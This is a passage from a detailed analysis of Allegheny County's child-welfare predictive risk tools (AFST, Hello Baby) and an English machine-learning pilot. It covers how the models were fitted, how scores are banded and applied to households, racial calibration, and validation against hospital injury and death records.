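The hospital comparisons give the county some grounds for linking the score to harm, since children with higher scores also had more injuries. But the score is not a probability of harm, because the developers fitted the model to placements. It could rank children reasonably well by danger and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how many will be hurt.

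A score of 20 places a child in the top 5 percent for predicted placement, and fewer than half of the children with that score go into care, according to the ACLU. The score does not give a probability of placement. A parent who read only the current page might reasonably conclude that the county expects a child with a score of 20 to come to harm.

### Hello Baby

In September 2020, Allegheny County began using a second model, also trained on removals, to decide which families of newborns to offer the most intensive help. The programme, Hello Baby, resembles New Zealand's plan to score every baby at birth, which the country never carried out. All families can get some support. The model divides them into three levels, and local organizations contact those at the highest level.

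Vaithianathan and colleagues built the model from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. It predicts whether a child will be removed from home before their third birthday because of maltreatment. The predictors come from birth records and from county systems such as child protection, homelessness services and criminal justice. The developers left out health records because the county holds them only for people who use publicly funded care. They also left children who died during the follow-up period out of the training data, since a judge could no longer remove them. A baby killed by a parent before any removal would not have counted as an example of a child at risk.

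In test data, the model had an AUC of 0.93, much higher than V2's 0.76, but its task was easier. Most newborns have little chance of going into care, and many of their parents have few county records, so they are comparatively easy to tell apart from high-risk babies. The AFST has to rank children whom somebody has already reported. The difference in AUC therefore does not show that the developers found a better way to predict removal.

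Families with the highest 5 percent of scores qualify for the most intensive help. Judges removed 19.9 percent of the children in that group by age three, and those removals made up 54.1 percent of the total. For every 1,000 births, the model would select 50 babies, and about 10 of them would go into care, as would about 8 of the other 950. The model is therefore good at identifying a small group at high risk of removal, even though four out of five of the selected babies stay with their parents.

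The scores were also related to more direct signs of harm. Babies in the top 5 percent died or nearly died from violence, accidents or maltreatment at 5.5 times the rate of other babies (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 9.0). Simpler rules, which chose teenage mothers or a random set of families on Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes), gave lower ratios, between 2.8 and 3.3. The ratio for removal itself was about 20. The model is much better at identifying babies whom a judge will remove than babies who will be badly hurt, as one would expect of a model built to predict removal.

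A poor proxy does less damage here than at the hotline. If the model wrongly selects a family, the family gets an offer of help it may not need, whereas a wrong decision at the hotline can send an investigator to its home. Mothers learn at the hospital that the county will use their data, and they get a postcard they can return to opt out. The county runs the model six weeks after the birth, and families must consent before they enrol. Some parents may still object to a government agency scoring their newborn by default.

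It is unknown whether the help prevents maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found only two home-visiting programmes had reduced maltreatment by a statistically significant amount in randomized trials. Later versions of those programmes have had weaker or inconsistent results. The researchers describe an evaluation of Hello Baby as the next step. Removals would be an awkward measure of its success, because home visitors may prevent some removals but also notice dangers that lead to others. Two of the four researchers receive funding for work with the county, which is another reason to want an outside evaluation.

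### The English pilot

In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care tried to predict similar events and published poor results in September 2020. It worked with four councils responsible for children's services, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, and CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021) lists them all. Several involve a child protection plan, which is a formal plan for a child who is at risk but may still live at home. In the table, "care" means that the child became "looked after", the English legal term.

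| Starting point | Event to predict |
|---|---|
| Case closed with no further action | New contact within 12 months that leads to a plan or care |
| Case closed with no further action | Open case within 12 months, without a plan or care |
| Contact with children's services (two councils) | Plan or care within 6 to 12 months |
| Referral | Plan, care, adoption or a related court order between 3 months and 2 years later |
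| Early help completed | Referral to statutory services within 12 months |
| Assessment | Plan within 1 to 12 months |
| Assessment | Care within 1 to 12 months |

Only the last outcome is close to the AFST's target, and even it differs because English parents can agree to a child becoming looked after without a court order. The pilot therefore tested whether models could predict which cases would escalate, and provides little evidence about whether placement is a good proxy for harm.

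Before they began, the researchers defined success as an average precision above 0.65. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, and average precision summarizes it over all the possible cut-offs for flagging a child. A model that guessed at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. For seven of the eight outcomes, that share was only 2 to 7 percent, so 0.65 was a demanding target, though the researchers regarded it as too low for a model in real use.

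None of the 24 models reached it. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, they missed four out of five children who had the outcome and were wrong about six out of ten of the children they flagged. In 1,000 cases where 50 children have the outcome, a model with those error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50. A social worker who trusted the model might drop a justified concern because it had not flagged the child.

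Ten of the models nevertheless had AUCs above 0.65. The researchers called this an "easy win" because the models scored well mostly by recognizing the many cases that were never going to escalate. Hello Baby has the same gap between AUC and precision, with an AUC of 0.93 and about one correct prediction for every five babies selected. Comparing an American model's AUC with an English model's precision therefore doesn't show which country's model is better.

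The pilot had practical limitations that may not apply everywhere. Each council supplied three to seven years of data, and more cases might have improved the results of just over half the models. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved the results in some tests and worsened them in others. Michael Sanders, who led the centre, thought changes in staff and ways of working had made the text unreliable for prediction. He argued that anyone who said such models worked should publish how well they performed.

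In a survey of 129 social workers, only 26 percent supported even the most popular use of predictive models, identifying families for early help, and 34 percent thought that nobody in their field should use them. Hackney, a London borough, had already dropped a commercial system in late 2019 because it did not deliver the expected benefits. According to Oxford University Department of Education's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children’s social care*, a separate ethics review published in January 2020 concluded that councils should not use machine learning without proper ethical oversight and called for national rules on responsible design.

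After the pilot, the Department for Education still expected more councils to adopt machine learning and said that the findings would improve the evidence. The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* advises children's services to decide whether analytics suits their problem before building anything, and to choose a method that matches their data quality and technical skills. It suggests that teams with less expertise use descriptive analytics, which summarizes existing cases without forecasting what will happen to a child. Lawyers still dispute the government's support for councils' use of AI. Bath, a family law barrister, assesses that policy in *Predictive AI in children's social care* and calls for a pause before councils proceed.

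## How predicted placement becomes a score from 1 to 20

In V2, the developers estimated each child's chance of placement (removal from home by a judge), converted it to a rank from 1 to 20, and took the highest rank on the referral as the score. County rules then determine whether the call screener sees that number or a label such as "high risk".

### Fitting the V2 model

The developers started with 82,211 records of children named in referrals between April 2010 and July 2014. Each record describes one child on one referral, so a child named in three referrals has three records. Because the model predicts placement after an investigation, the developers kept only the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in. They used about 70 percent of these for training and held back the other 13,577 for testing, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

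Each record came with 451 candidate predictors. Those kept in the final model include whether the child is under one, how many referrals the child had in the past 90 days, how many months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether the call came in the morning. The jail predictors cover only Allegheny County's jail, so they don't distinguish a father who spent last year in jail in Ohio from one who has never been in jail.

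The model is a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor x by a weight b, adds up the results, and converts the total z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose b₀ is −3, being under one adds 0.9 to z, and a referral in the past 90 days adds 0.6. (These weights are invented.) An older child with no recent referral has z = −3 and a 5 percent chance of placement. A baby with one recent referral has z = −1.5 and an 18 percent chance.

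Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that best fit the training records. With 451 predictors, some will fit by coincidence. For example, if several children whose calls came in the morning happened to go into care, the morning predictor would get a weight that does not help predict new cases. This is presumably why the method reached an AUC of only 0.64 on the test records when the developers tried it.

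They chose *LASSO* regression instead, which penalizes large weights. It finds the weights that make this total as small as possible:

−(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ × Σ |bⱼ|

Here n is the number of training records, and yᵢ is 1 if child i went into placement and 0 if not. The part before λ measures how badly the predictions fit. A placed child adds 0.22 to the sum if the model predicted an 80 percent chance of placement, but 2.30 if it predicted 10 percent. The last part multiplies the penalty λ by the sum of the weights' absolute values, leaving out b₀. A predictor stays in the model only if its weight improves the fit by more than it adds to this last part. Otherwise its weight is exactly zero.

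The size of λ determines how many predictors remain in the model. To choose it, the developers divided the training records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, measured the AUC on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. According to the ACLU, they then took the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, which favours a simpler model when the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The chosen λ left 126 predictors.

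A predictor that LASSO drops may still be related to placement. For example, the number of referrals in the past year and the number in the past 18 months carry much of the same information, so LASSO may keep one and drop the other.

### The accuracy of V2 and the error in V1

On the test records, V2 had an AUC of 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.77), so it ranks a placed child above one who stayed at home about three times out of four. The AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap slightly, so the true difference could be small. The ACLU found an overall AUC of 0.739 using slightly different data and an updated version of the model.

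As in New York City's latest test, the test records came from the same years as the training records, so the result does not show how well V2 would rank children reported years later.

The developers originally reported an AUC for V1 of 0.76 without race as a predictor and 0.77 with it. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) explained why these figures were too high. The developers had divided the records at random, so one child could be in the training set while a brother or sister on the same referral was in the test set. Siblings share parents, an address and most of their family history, and judges often remove them together. Suppose three sisters go into care, and two of them are in the training set. A model that has learned details peculiar to this family will give the third sister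 a high score and appear to have predicted her removal, but those details would not help it predict removals in families outside the training set.

The developers had also selected V1's predictors using all the records, including those later used for testing. Chouldechova and colleagues corrected both mistakes in a copy of V1 and found an AUC of 0.74. The mistakes affected only the reported accuracy, since V1's weights and the scores that screeners saw stayed the same.

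The county later gave an even lower figure for V1, 0.70. In the 2018 paper, 0.70 is the AUC of a logistic regression that used all the available variables, not of the copy of V1, so the county may have quoted the wrong figure. If 0.74 is right, V2 improved on V1 by only about 0.02 rather than 0.06.

Siblings in the test set can inflate the AUC of more flexible methods even more. In April 2017 the developers reported that a random forest predicted placement with an AUC of 0.88. With a corrected split, Chouldechova and colleagues found 0.77. For V2, the developers kept all children from the same referral on one side of the split. The random forest then had almost no advantage over LASSO, with an AUC of 0.763 compared with 0.760. The developers chose LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and check than hundreds of decision trees.

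### Twenty equal bands

The model gives each child a probability of placement. To turn these probabilities into scores, the developers sorted the test records by predicted probability and cut the list into 20 equal groups of about 680 records. Children in the lowest group score 1, and those in the highest group score 20. When a new call arrives, each child gets the score of the group their probability falls into.

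A score therefore shows how a child's predicted probability ranks against those of children the county investigated between 2010 and 2014. A child who scored 20 in 2021 had a predicted probability in the top 5 percent by the standard of those earlier children, but not necessarily among children reported in 2021. If families' records have changed since then, more or fewer than 5 percent of children may now score 20.

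Chouldechova and colleagues write that the choice of 20 bands "was not a principled decision". Each band contains the same number of children, but the top bands cover a wider range of predicted risk because most children's predicted chances of placement are low and close together. Two children who both score 19 can differ more in predicted risk than two children who score 6 and 10.

The Colorado version of the tool displays the probability as well as the score, which makes it easier to see that predicted risk rises faster near the top of the scale. According to *Better Together?*, the predicted chance of removal within two years is less than 0.5 percent for a child who scores 1, 14 percent for a score of 15, and 48 percent for a score of 20. A score of 15 is three quarters of 20, but it corresponds to less than a third of the predicted risk. Moving from 1 to 15 adds about 14 percentage points,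 and moving from 15 to 20 adds another 34.

In each version, the highest possible score, 20, corresponds to roughly even odds of placement. The model predicts that judges will remove 48 of every 100 Colorado children who score 20. In V2's test records, about 55 percent of children with that score went into placement. The ACLU's statement that fewer than half do so relies on an earlier analysis of V1.

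Showing people the probability may not be enough to make them use it. Workers in the Colorado trial knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but they appear to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

### Rules for high and low scores

The tool calculates a score for every child on the referral, and the county applies its rules to the highest one. A *high-risk protocol* makes investigation the default, and a *low-risk protocol* makes screening out the default. Both also depend on the children's ages. The county has changed the rules since V2 began, as its 2019 report and its Allegheny County Department of Human Services brief of April 2024 show:

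| Rule | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: highest score | 18 to 20 | 18 to 20 |
| High risk: ages | At least one child aged 16 or younger | At least one child younger than 16 |
| Low risk: highest score | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Low risk: ages | All children 12 or older | All children 7 or older |

The change in the high-risk age limit may only be a correction, since V2's on-screen message already included "Children Under Age 16". In 2018, the developers had planned to lower the score threshold from 18 to 16, but V2 kept it at 18.

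The low-risk rule changed more. Suppose the only child on a referral is eight years old and scores 11. In 2019 the screener would have seen the score, and the county would have made no recommendation. In 2024 the screener would have seen a low-risk label, and the default would have been to screen the referral out. The county could therefore treat the family differently even if the model and the family's records stayed the same.

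In 2019 the county put 24 percent of referrals in the high-risk group, 4 percent in the low-risk group and 72 percent in neither. Screeners see the numerical score only for referrals in neither group. For the others, screeners see the group label instead, so they cannot tell whether a high-risk family scored 18 or 20.

A supervisor can override either default but must give written reasons for screening out a high-risk referral. Screening in a low-risk referral does not need a supervisor's special approval, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The rules therefore make it easier to screen in a referral against the tool's recommendation than to screen one out.

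### One label for the whole household

The ACLU describes a hypothetical family to show what happens when the highest score represents everyone:

| Child's age | Score | Role in the referral |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Alleged victim |
| 10 | 10 | Sibling |
| 15 | 18 | Sibling |

The highest score is 18 and at least one child is under 16, so the screener sees a high-risk label for the household. The call was about the five-year-old, whose own score is in the bottom quarter. The screener can't tell from the label that the 15-year-old's records produced the high score.

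The child with the high score does not have to be the one who meets the age condition. If the oldest sibling were 17 rather than 15, the family would still be high risk, because the household would have one child with a score of 18 and two children under 16.

The county considers every child because its staff do not label the "victim" consistently. If screeners saw only the five-year-old's score, they could miss the records about the 15-year-old. But the county could consider every child without reducing their scores to one number. The Colorado tool, for example, lists each child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

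Using the highest score also puts more households in the top group. By design, 15 percent of the children in the data used to set the bands score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child scored 18 or more would be 28 percent (1 − 0.85²) with two children and 39 percent with three. If siblings always had the same score, the chance would stay at 15 percent. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller than it would be if their scores were unrelated. The county's figure is 24 percent, for referrals that name a little over two children on average.

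In its audit, the ACLU applied the household rule to the test records, counting a household as Black if the records identified at least one person on the referral as Black. The rule put 33 percent of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20 percent of other households. In children's individual scores, the two groups received most scores at similar rates but differed at 1 and 20. Using one score for the household made the gap at the top much wider.

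Larger families cannot explain the whole gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The figures do not show whether children in the two groups were in equal danger. But a decision about how to present the scores, made after the developers had fitted the model, can change which families the county investigates by default.

The published AUCs do not measure this last step, because the developers compared each child's score with that child's own outcome, while a screener sees one number or label for the whole referral. When the ACLU measured accuracy in ways closer to how staff use the tool, it sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger differences between racial groups.

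### What ranking accuracy leaves out

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability would not change the AUC, but a child with a 40 percent chance of placement would appear to have a 20 percent chance. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 children with a predicted 20 percent chance go into placement.

Scores from 1 to 20 are not probabilities, but the same score can still correspond to different placement rates in different groups. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this in their copy of V1. Among investigated children who scored 20, about 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of White children went into placement. A White child who scored 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child who scored 18. A screener who treated all scores of 20 alike would have overestimated White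 children's chance of placement relative to Black children's.

The 2019 report on V2 compares the groups differently. Black children in the high-risk group were 3.1 times as likely to go into placement as other Black children. For children who were not Black, the ratio was 3.2. The developers took this as evidence that the model was not miscalibrated, but two groups can have similar ratios and very different placement rates. Suppose that in one group 60 percent of high-risk children and 20 percent of the rest went into placement, and that in the other group the figures were 30 and 10 percent. The ratio would be 3 in both groups, but high-risk children in the first group would be twice as likely to go into placement as those in the second.

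The AUC also averages over every possible threshold, while the county uses specific ones. The developers compared four methods by applying the high-risk rule to the test referrals. In the table, a referral counts as ending in placement if at least one child on it went into care within two years.

| Method | AUC | Referrals labelled high risk | High-risk referrals that ended in placement | Placements that the label caught |
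|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 23.4 percent | 35.4 percent | 39.3 percent |
| LASSO (used in V2) | 0.76 | 23.8 percent | 47.6 percent | 53.7 percent |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 25.1 percent | 47.6 percent | 56.6 percent |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 26.2 percent | 46.2 percent | 57.4 percent |

(XGBoost is another method that combines many decision trees. The report's text gives slightly different figures for LASSO: 43 percent of high-risk referrals ended in placement, and the label caught 55 percent of placements.)

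For every 1,000 investigated referrals, V2 would label 238 high risk, and 113 of those would end in placement. Another 98 placements, nearly half of the total, would come from the 762 referrals without the label.

The same figures give two very different rates of false alarm. Of the 238 high-risk referrals, 125 would not end in placement, which is 53 percent. A parent who learns that the county has labelled the family high risk would want to know this rate. Of all 1,000 referrals, 789 would not end in placement, and the same 125 are 16 percent of those. Researchers usually report this second rate, called the *false positive rate*.

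LASSO, the random forest and XGBoost have almost the same AUC, but in 1,000 referrals XGBoost would catch about 121 placements and LASSO 113. XGBoost would also label 24 more families high risk. The choice between them depends on whether the extra placements caught justify the extra investigations, which can't be decided from the AUC.

The low-risk rule was much more selective: it would label 41 of the 1,000 referrals low risk, and 3 of those would end in placement. These figures are for the narrow 2019 rule and may not hold for the wider rule the county used in 2024.

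These rates come from referrals that staff had screened in, so the error rates among screened-out families are unknown. The rates also measure mistakes in predicting placement, not in deciding whom to investigate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an investigation can be justified even if the child stays at home.

### What is public about V3

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, write that V3 is the latest version and has been in use since July 2019. That date is hard to reconcile with the ACLU's account. In July 2021 the county gave the ACLU the weights of the model it was then using, which the auditors describe as an updated V2. They use "V3" for a version the county was using by 2023. The county may have updated the model without changing its number, or the two groups may use the same name for different models.

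According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, V3 still predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years if staff screen in the referral. It uses the child's birth record and records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county services, but not race. The ACLU says the version it calls V3 includes diagnoses of mental health and behavioural disorders, most of which V2 left out. Scores from V1, V2 and V3 are strongly correlated.

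The county says in its 2024 brief that it may show several scores for different outcomes instead of a single score. If it labelled each score with its outcome, which V1's display did not do, a screener could see, for example, that a child had a high chance of placement but a low chance of a hospital visit for an injury.

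## Hospital injuries and deaths as a check from outside the agency

The AFST's developers used hospital records to check whether placement scores reflect danger to children or only the way the child welfare system treats families. This is *external validation*, which means testing a score against an outcome that comes from another source and played no part in training the model.

### What would count as passing

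Finding more injuries among high-scoring children is only weak evidence that the tool works. A model that simply gave poor families high scores would probably show the same pattern, because children in run-down housing or near busy roads have more accidents.

The result is more convincing if the injuries came after the score and if the link is much stronger for assaults than for falls. The scores should also have no link with illnesses that parents do not cause. The developers checked this with cancer and called it a "placebo" test. If high-scoring children also had more cancer visits, the reason might be that they used this hospital more than other children or that analysts matched their records more successfully, and either could also explain their extra injuries.

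### Version 1: injury rates by score

For V1, the developers worked with Rachel Berger and Srinivasan Suresh, two doctors at UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. A third party matched the hospital's patients with children in the county's referrals by name, date of birth and Social Security number. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 64,371 children were named in referrals between April 2010 and May 2016. Of these, 16,371 had visited the emergency department or stayed in the hospital at least once between February 2002 and December 2015.

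The developers took the highest placement score from any of a child's referrals, then calculated how many children at each score had a given type of injury.

| Recorded injury | Children who scored 1 | Children who scored 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 0.18 percent | 3.14 percent | 17 |
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03 percent | 0.65 percent | 21 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79 percent | 5.25 percent | 1.4 |

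The strongest part of this result is that visits for assaults rose more steeply with the score than visits for falls. If high-scoring children had simply used the hospital more, both should have risen about equally. But an assault need not involve a parent. V1 used children's own juvenile probation records as predictors, so some high scorers may have been teenagers who got into fights.

The table also includes injuries regardless of when they happened. A boy could break his arm in 2005, first be referred to the county in 2013 and score 20, and his injury would count as evidence that the score works. An injury can also contribute to a high score. If a hospital doctor reports an assault and other people later call about the same family, the model uses the earlier referrals as predictors when it scores the later ones. Using each child's highest score makes this worse, because a child with six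 referrals has six chances of a high score.

Another calculation avoids most of these problems. For hospital visits between April 2012 and December 2015, the developers averaged each child's highest placement score from the two years before the visit. The average was 14.96 for 433 assaults and 11.97 for 1,090 accidental falls. It was 17.23 for injuries due to abandonment or neglect, but there were only 13. Assaulted children therefore had higher scores than children who fell, even when only scores from before the visit were counted, although a gap of 3 points is less striking than a ratio of 17.

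### Version 2: odds ratios and the cancer comparison

The developers repeated the test for V2 with the same matched records. They used either a child's highest score or the score from a randomly chosen referral, and counted either injuries at any time or only injuries after the referral. Injuries rose with the score under all four combinations.

They also counted hospital visits after the referral and compared referrals that met the high-risk rule with all others, reporting the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10 percent of other children had an injury visit, a ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 percent of high-risk children had one. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

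| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 (1.67 to 1.80) | 1.41 (1.35 to 1.48) | 1.89 (1.79 to 2.00) |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 (1.34 to 1.59) | 1.23 (1.10 to 1.37) | 1.60 (1.41 to 1.83) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 (1.48 to 1.97) | 1.30 (1.05 to 1.60) | 2.23 (1.83 to 2.72) |
| Cancer | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) | 0.90 (0.61 to 1.32) | 1.68 (1.16 to 2.43) |

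The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded from the V2 tests that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". The odds ratios do not support the word "only", because the ratio was lower for abusive injuries than for injuries of all kinds. If the score specifically predicted abuse, one would expect the ratio to be higher for abusive injuries.

Among non-Black children, the high-risk label was linked to cancer about as strongly as to abusive injury. The reported interval makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the comparison used 82,211 records of 46,507 children, so a child with cancer and four referrals could count four times. Unless the developers allowed for this, the true intervals are wider. If the link is real, high-risk families may have used this hospital more than other non-Black families did, which would also explain some of their extra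 injury visits.

The high-risk rule probably also weakened the ratios. The rule uses the highest score on a referral, so if the developers labeled every child named, as the county does, the high-risk group included siblings with low scores. The ratios would then understate how well individual scores track injuries, but they would be closer to what the label means to a screener.

### The 2020 study

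In 2020 *JAMA Pediatrics* published a third comparison, which covered 47,305 Allegheny children and used records from the same hospital. The researchers compared the 5 percent of children with the highest placement scores to the half with the lowest.

Of every 100 children with the highest scores, 14.5 had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 of every 100 in the lower half. For injuries linked to abuse, the rates per 100 were 2.0 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.6) and 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3). For suicide attempts and self-harm, the rates were 1.0 and 0.1. The scores had no association with cancer.

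This study comes closest to a clear pass. Children with high scores had about three times the rate of injuries in general and about ten times the rate of abuse injuries as children with low scores, and the placebo test gave the expected result. The ratio of ten is much larger than V2's 1.46 partly because the 2020 study left out children with middle scores, whereas the V2 test compared roughly the top quarter of referrals with all the rest.

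The score is good at finding a small group of children whose injury rate is ten times that of the lower-scoring half, but the lower-scoring half contains about as many injured children because it is much larger. Among 1,000 referred children, about 1 of the 50 in the top 5 percent would have a hospital visit for an abuse injury, as would about 1 of the 500 in the lower half.

In all three tests the hospital records end in 2015, before screeners began using the AFST, so the tool could not have influenced them. Other county decisions could still have affected the records. Judges removed many of the high-scoring children from home, and if foster care kept those children safer, the tests understate the danger they would have faced at home.

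### Harm that leaves no hospital record

A child counts as uninjured in these tests if her parents took her to a different hospital or if the third party failed to match her records. The county chose the Children's Hospital because most local children use it. For V1, the developers excluded 33,081 hospital records, 19 percent of the total, that lacked a diagnosis or an admission time. Such gaps distort the results little if they are equally common among high- and low-scoring children. If high-scoring families are easier to match, perhaps because the county already holds more records on them, the gaps can make the scores look more closely related to injury than they are.

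Most violence against children never leads to a medical visit. *Medical Treatment Following Victimization in a National Sample of Children and Youth* (2022) combined two surveys covering 8,503 young people. Of these, 5,187 reported experiencing violence at some point, and 3.4 percent of the whole sample had had a medical visit because of it. Much of the violence was presumably minor, but parents who have hurt a child badly also have a reason to avoid doctors.

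Neglect often causes no injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70 percent of the infants had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Many GPS referrals concern neglect, so a link between scores and injuries does not show that the scores predict which of these children are neglected.

Poverty could also explain part of the link. V2's predictors include the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth. If these raise a child's score, and poorer children have more accidents, scores and injuries will rise together even among children nobody has mistreated. The V1 and V2 comparisons did not adjust for income. Accidents alone can't easily explain the steep rise in assaults in V1, but the V2 odds ratios are small enough that poverty could account for much of them.

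### How doctors come to record abuse

A doctor can record a fracture from an X-ray but must also suspect that someone caused it before recording it as abuse. Tests that use abuse diagnoses therefore depend partly on whom doctors suspect.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined children admitted to American hospitals with injuries in five separate years between 2006 and 2019. The weighted sample represented 634,309 patients, 13,579 of whom had a code for suspected or confirmed abuse. The researchers left out assault codes because they could not reliably tell attacks by adults from attacks by other children. V1's assault figures have the same problem.

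The odds of an abuse code were 1.75 times as high for Black children as for White children. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, the severity of the injury and other factors, the ratio fell to 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). For Hispanic children, the ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.71. Most of the raw difference between Black and White children was therefore associated with other recorded characteristics, and the small remainder could reflect bias or a difference in risk that the records omit.

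The adjustment could also hide some bias. Medicaid covered 77 percent of the children with an abuse code and 42 percent of the others. If doctors suspect parents more readily when the family is on Medicaid, comparing only families with the same insurance removes that bias from the result along with the effect of poverty.

An earlier study by some of the same Stanford researchers used a national registry of injured patients. Black children made up 33 percent of suspected abuse cases, although Black people were 12 percent of the population, according to HealthDay's *Racial Disparities Seen in Suspected Child Abuse Cases* (2023). The White children in those cases tended to be more severely injured, as one would expect if doctors needed to see a worse injury before they suspected a White family. Stephanie Chao, who worked on both studies, warned in an interview with Stanford Medicine (2023) that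 a doctor who thinks abuse is impossible in a well-off White family may send a child back into danger.

Doctors also find more abuse where they look harder. A *skeletal survey* is a set of X-rays of the whole body that can reveal hidden or healing fractures. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study at 39 hospitals in which doctors ordered one for 84 percent of Black infants with traumatic brain injuries but only 67.8 percent of White infants. Suppose 100 infants in each group have fractures that only a survey would reveal, and doctors can't tell beforehand which infants have them. They would find 84 cases among the Black infants and 68 among the White infants, so recorded abuse would be almost a quarter higher among the Black infants even though the true rates were the same.

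These disparities differ between hospitals. *Health Inequities in Pediatric Trauma* describes a study of head injuries at 18 sites, where racial and ethnic differences in evaluation and reporting were significant at only two, and almost entirely among patients at low risk of having been abused. National figures therefore cannot show how doctors at the Pittsburgh hospital behaved. Researchers also disagree about what causes the disparities. *An exploratory study of addressing bias for child abuse teams* gives two competing explanations, either racial bias or risk factors, such as economic insecurity, that are more common among Black children.

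Uneven suspicion could help explain why V2's high-risk label was less closely related to abusive injuries among Black children. If doctors wrongly diagnosed abuse more often in Black children, the link with the score would weaken. But bias in abuse diagnoses cannot be the whole explanation, because the same gap appears for injuries of any kind (1.41 compared with 1.89), which doctors can record without suspecting abuse.

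### A model trained on medical diagnoses

Some researchers have used a doctor's diagnosis of abuse as the target outcome rather than as a check. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, studied children born in New York State between 2006 and 2008 whose births Medicaid paid for. They matched 13,429 children who had a diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed abuse or neglect before age ten with 37,086 children without one. Their model used earlier insurance claims to predict which group each child belonged to, based on diagnoses such as bruising, asthma and convulsions and on the number and cost of medical visits.

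The model had an AUC of 0.62 in validation data, which Pac and colleagues contrast with 0.78 for the AFST. Their task was harder in one respect, because they had matched the two groups on characteristics such as county, race, sex and low birthweight, so the model could not use differences in these to tell the groups apart.

Pac and colleagues also appear to have swapped the model's sensitivity and specificity. They report a *sensitivity* of 98.5 percent, the share of children with an abuse code whom the model flagged, and a *specificity* of 9.5 percent, the share of the other children whom it left unflagged. Children with a code made up 26.6 percent of the sample. In 1,000 children, the model would then be right about 262 of the 266 with a code and 70 of the 734 without one, which is 33 percent accuracy. The reported accuracy is 74.8 percent, exactly what swapping the two figures gives. If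 they were swapped, the model raised few false alarms but missed about nine in ten of the children with an abuse code, and the paper's title is backwards. Flagging no children would give almost the same accuracy, 73.4 percent.

Pac and colleagues concluded that claims alone are not accurate enough to use. They also argue that diagnoses are plausibly less biased than reports to an agency, because parents seek medical care voluntarily. The studies of abuse codes give reason to doubt how much less biased diagnoses are.

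Their follow-up data are more encouraging about the diagnosis itself. Children with an abuse code were about three times as likely as the matched children to die within five years, and over four times as likely to visit an emergency department with an injury in the following year. Even if doctors apply these codes unevenly, the codes do identify children in greater danger. (Medicaid claims omit many deaths, so the comparison of deaths is less certain.)

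### Deaths as a check in Allegheny County

The AFST's developers could not train a model on the 21 deaths and near-deaths that followed an earlier referral, but they used such events to test the scores. The test of V1 included all 127 children who had ever been involved in an Act 33 event, Pennsylvania's category for deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. An increase of 10 percentage points in a child's predicted chance of placement was associated with an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of such an event, which is about half the average chance of 0.1 percent.

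Some of those children were not referred until after the event, so their scores could not have served as a warning. The V2 test counted only events more than 50 days after the referral. Each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 records (95 percent confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). Records scored 15 would therefore have about 0.7 more per 1,000 than records scored 5.

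The link is unlikely to be chance, but with so few deaths, the test is too imprecise to distinguish a good model from a poor one. The developers also ran it on an ordinary logistic regression, which had an AUC of only 0.64 for placement and which they had rejected for V2. The estimate was 0.061 per 1,000, not significantly different from the estimate for the better model.

### Los Angeles and Project AURA

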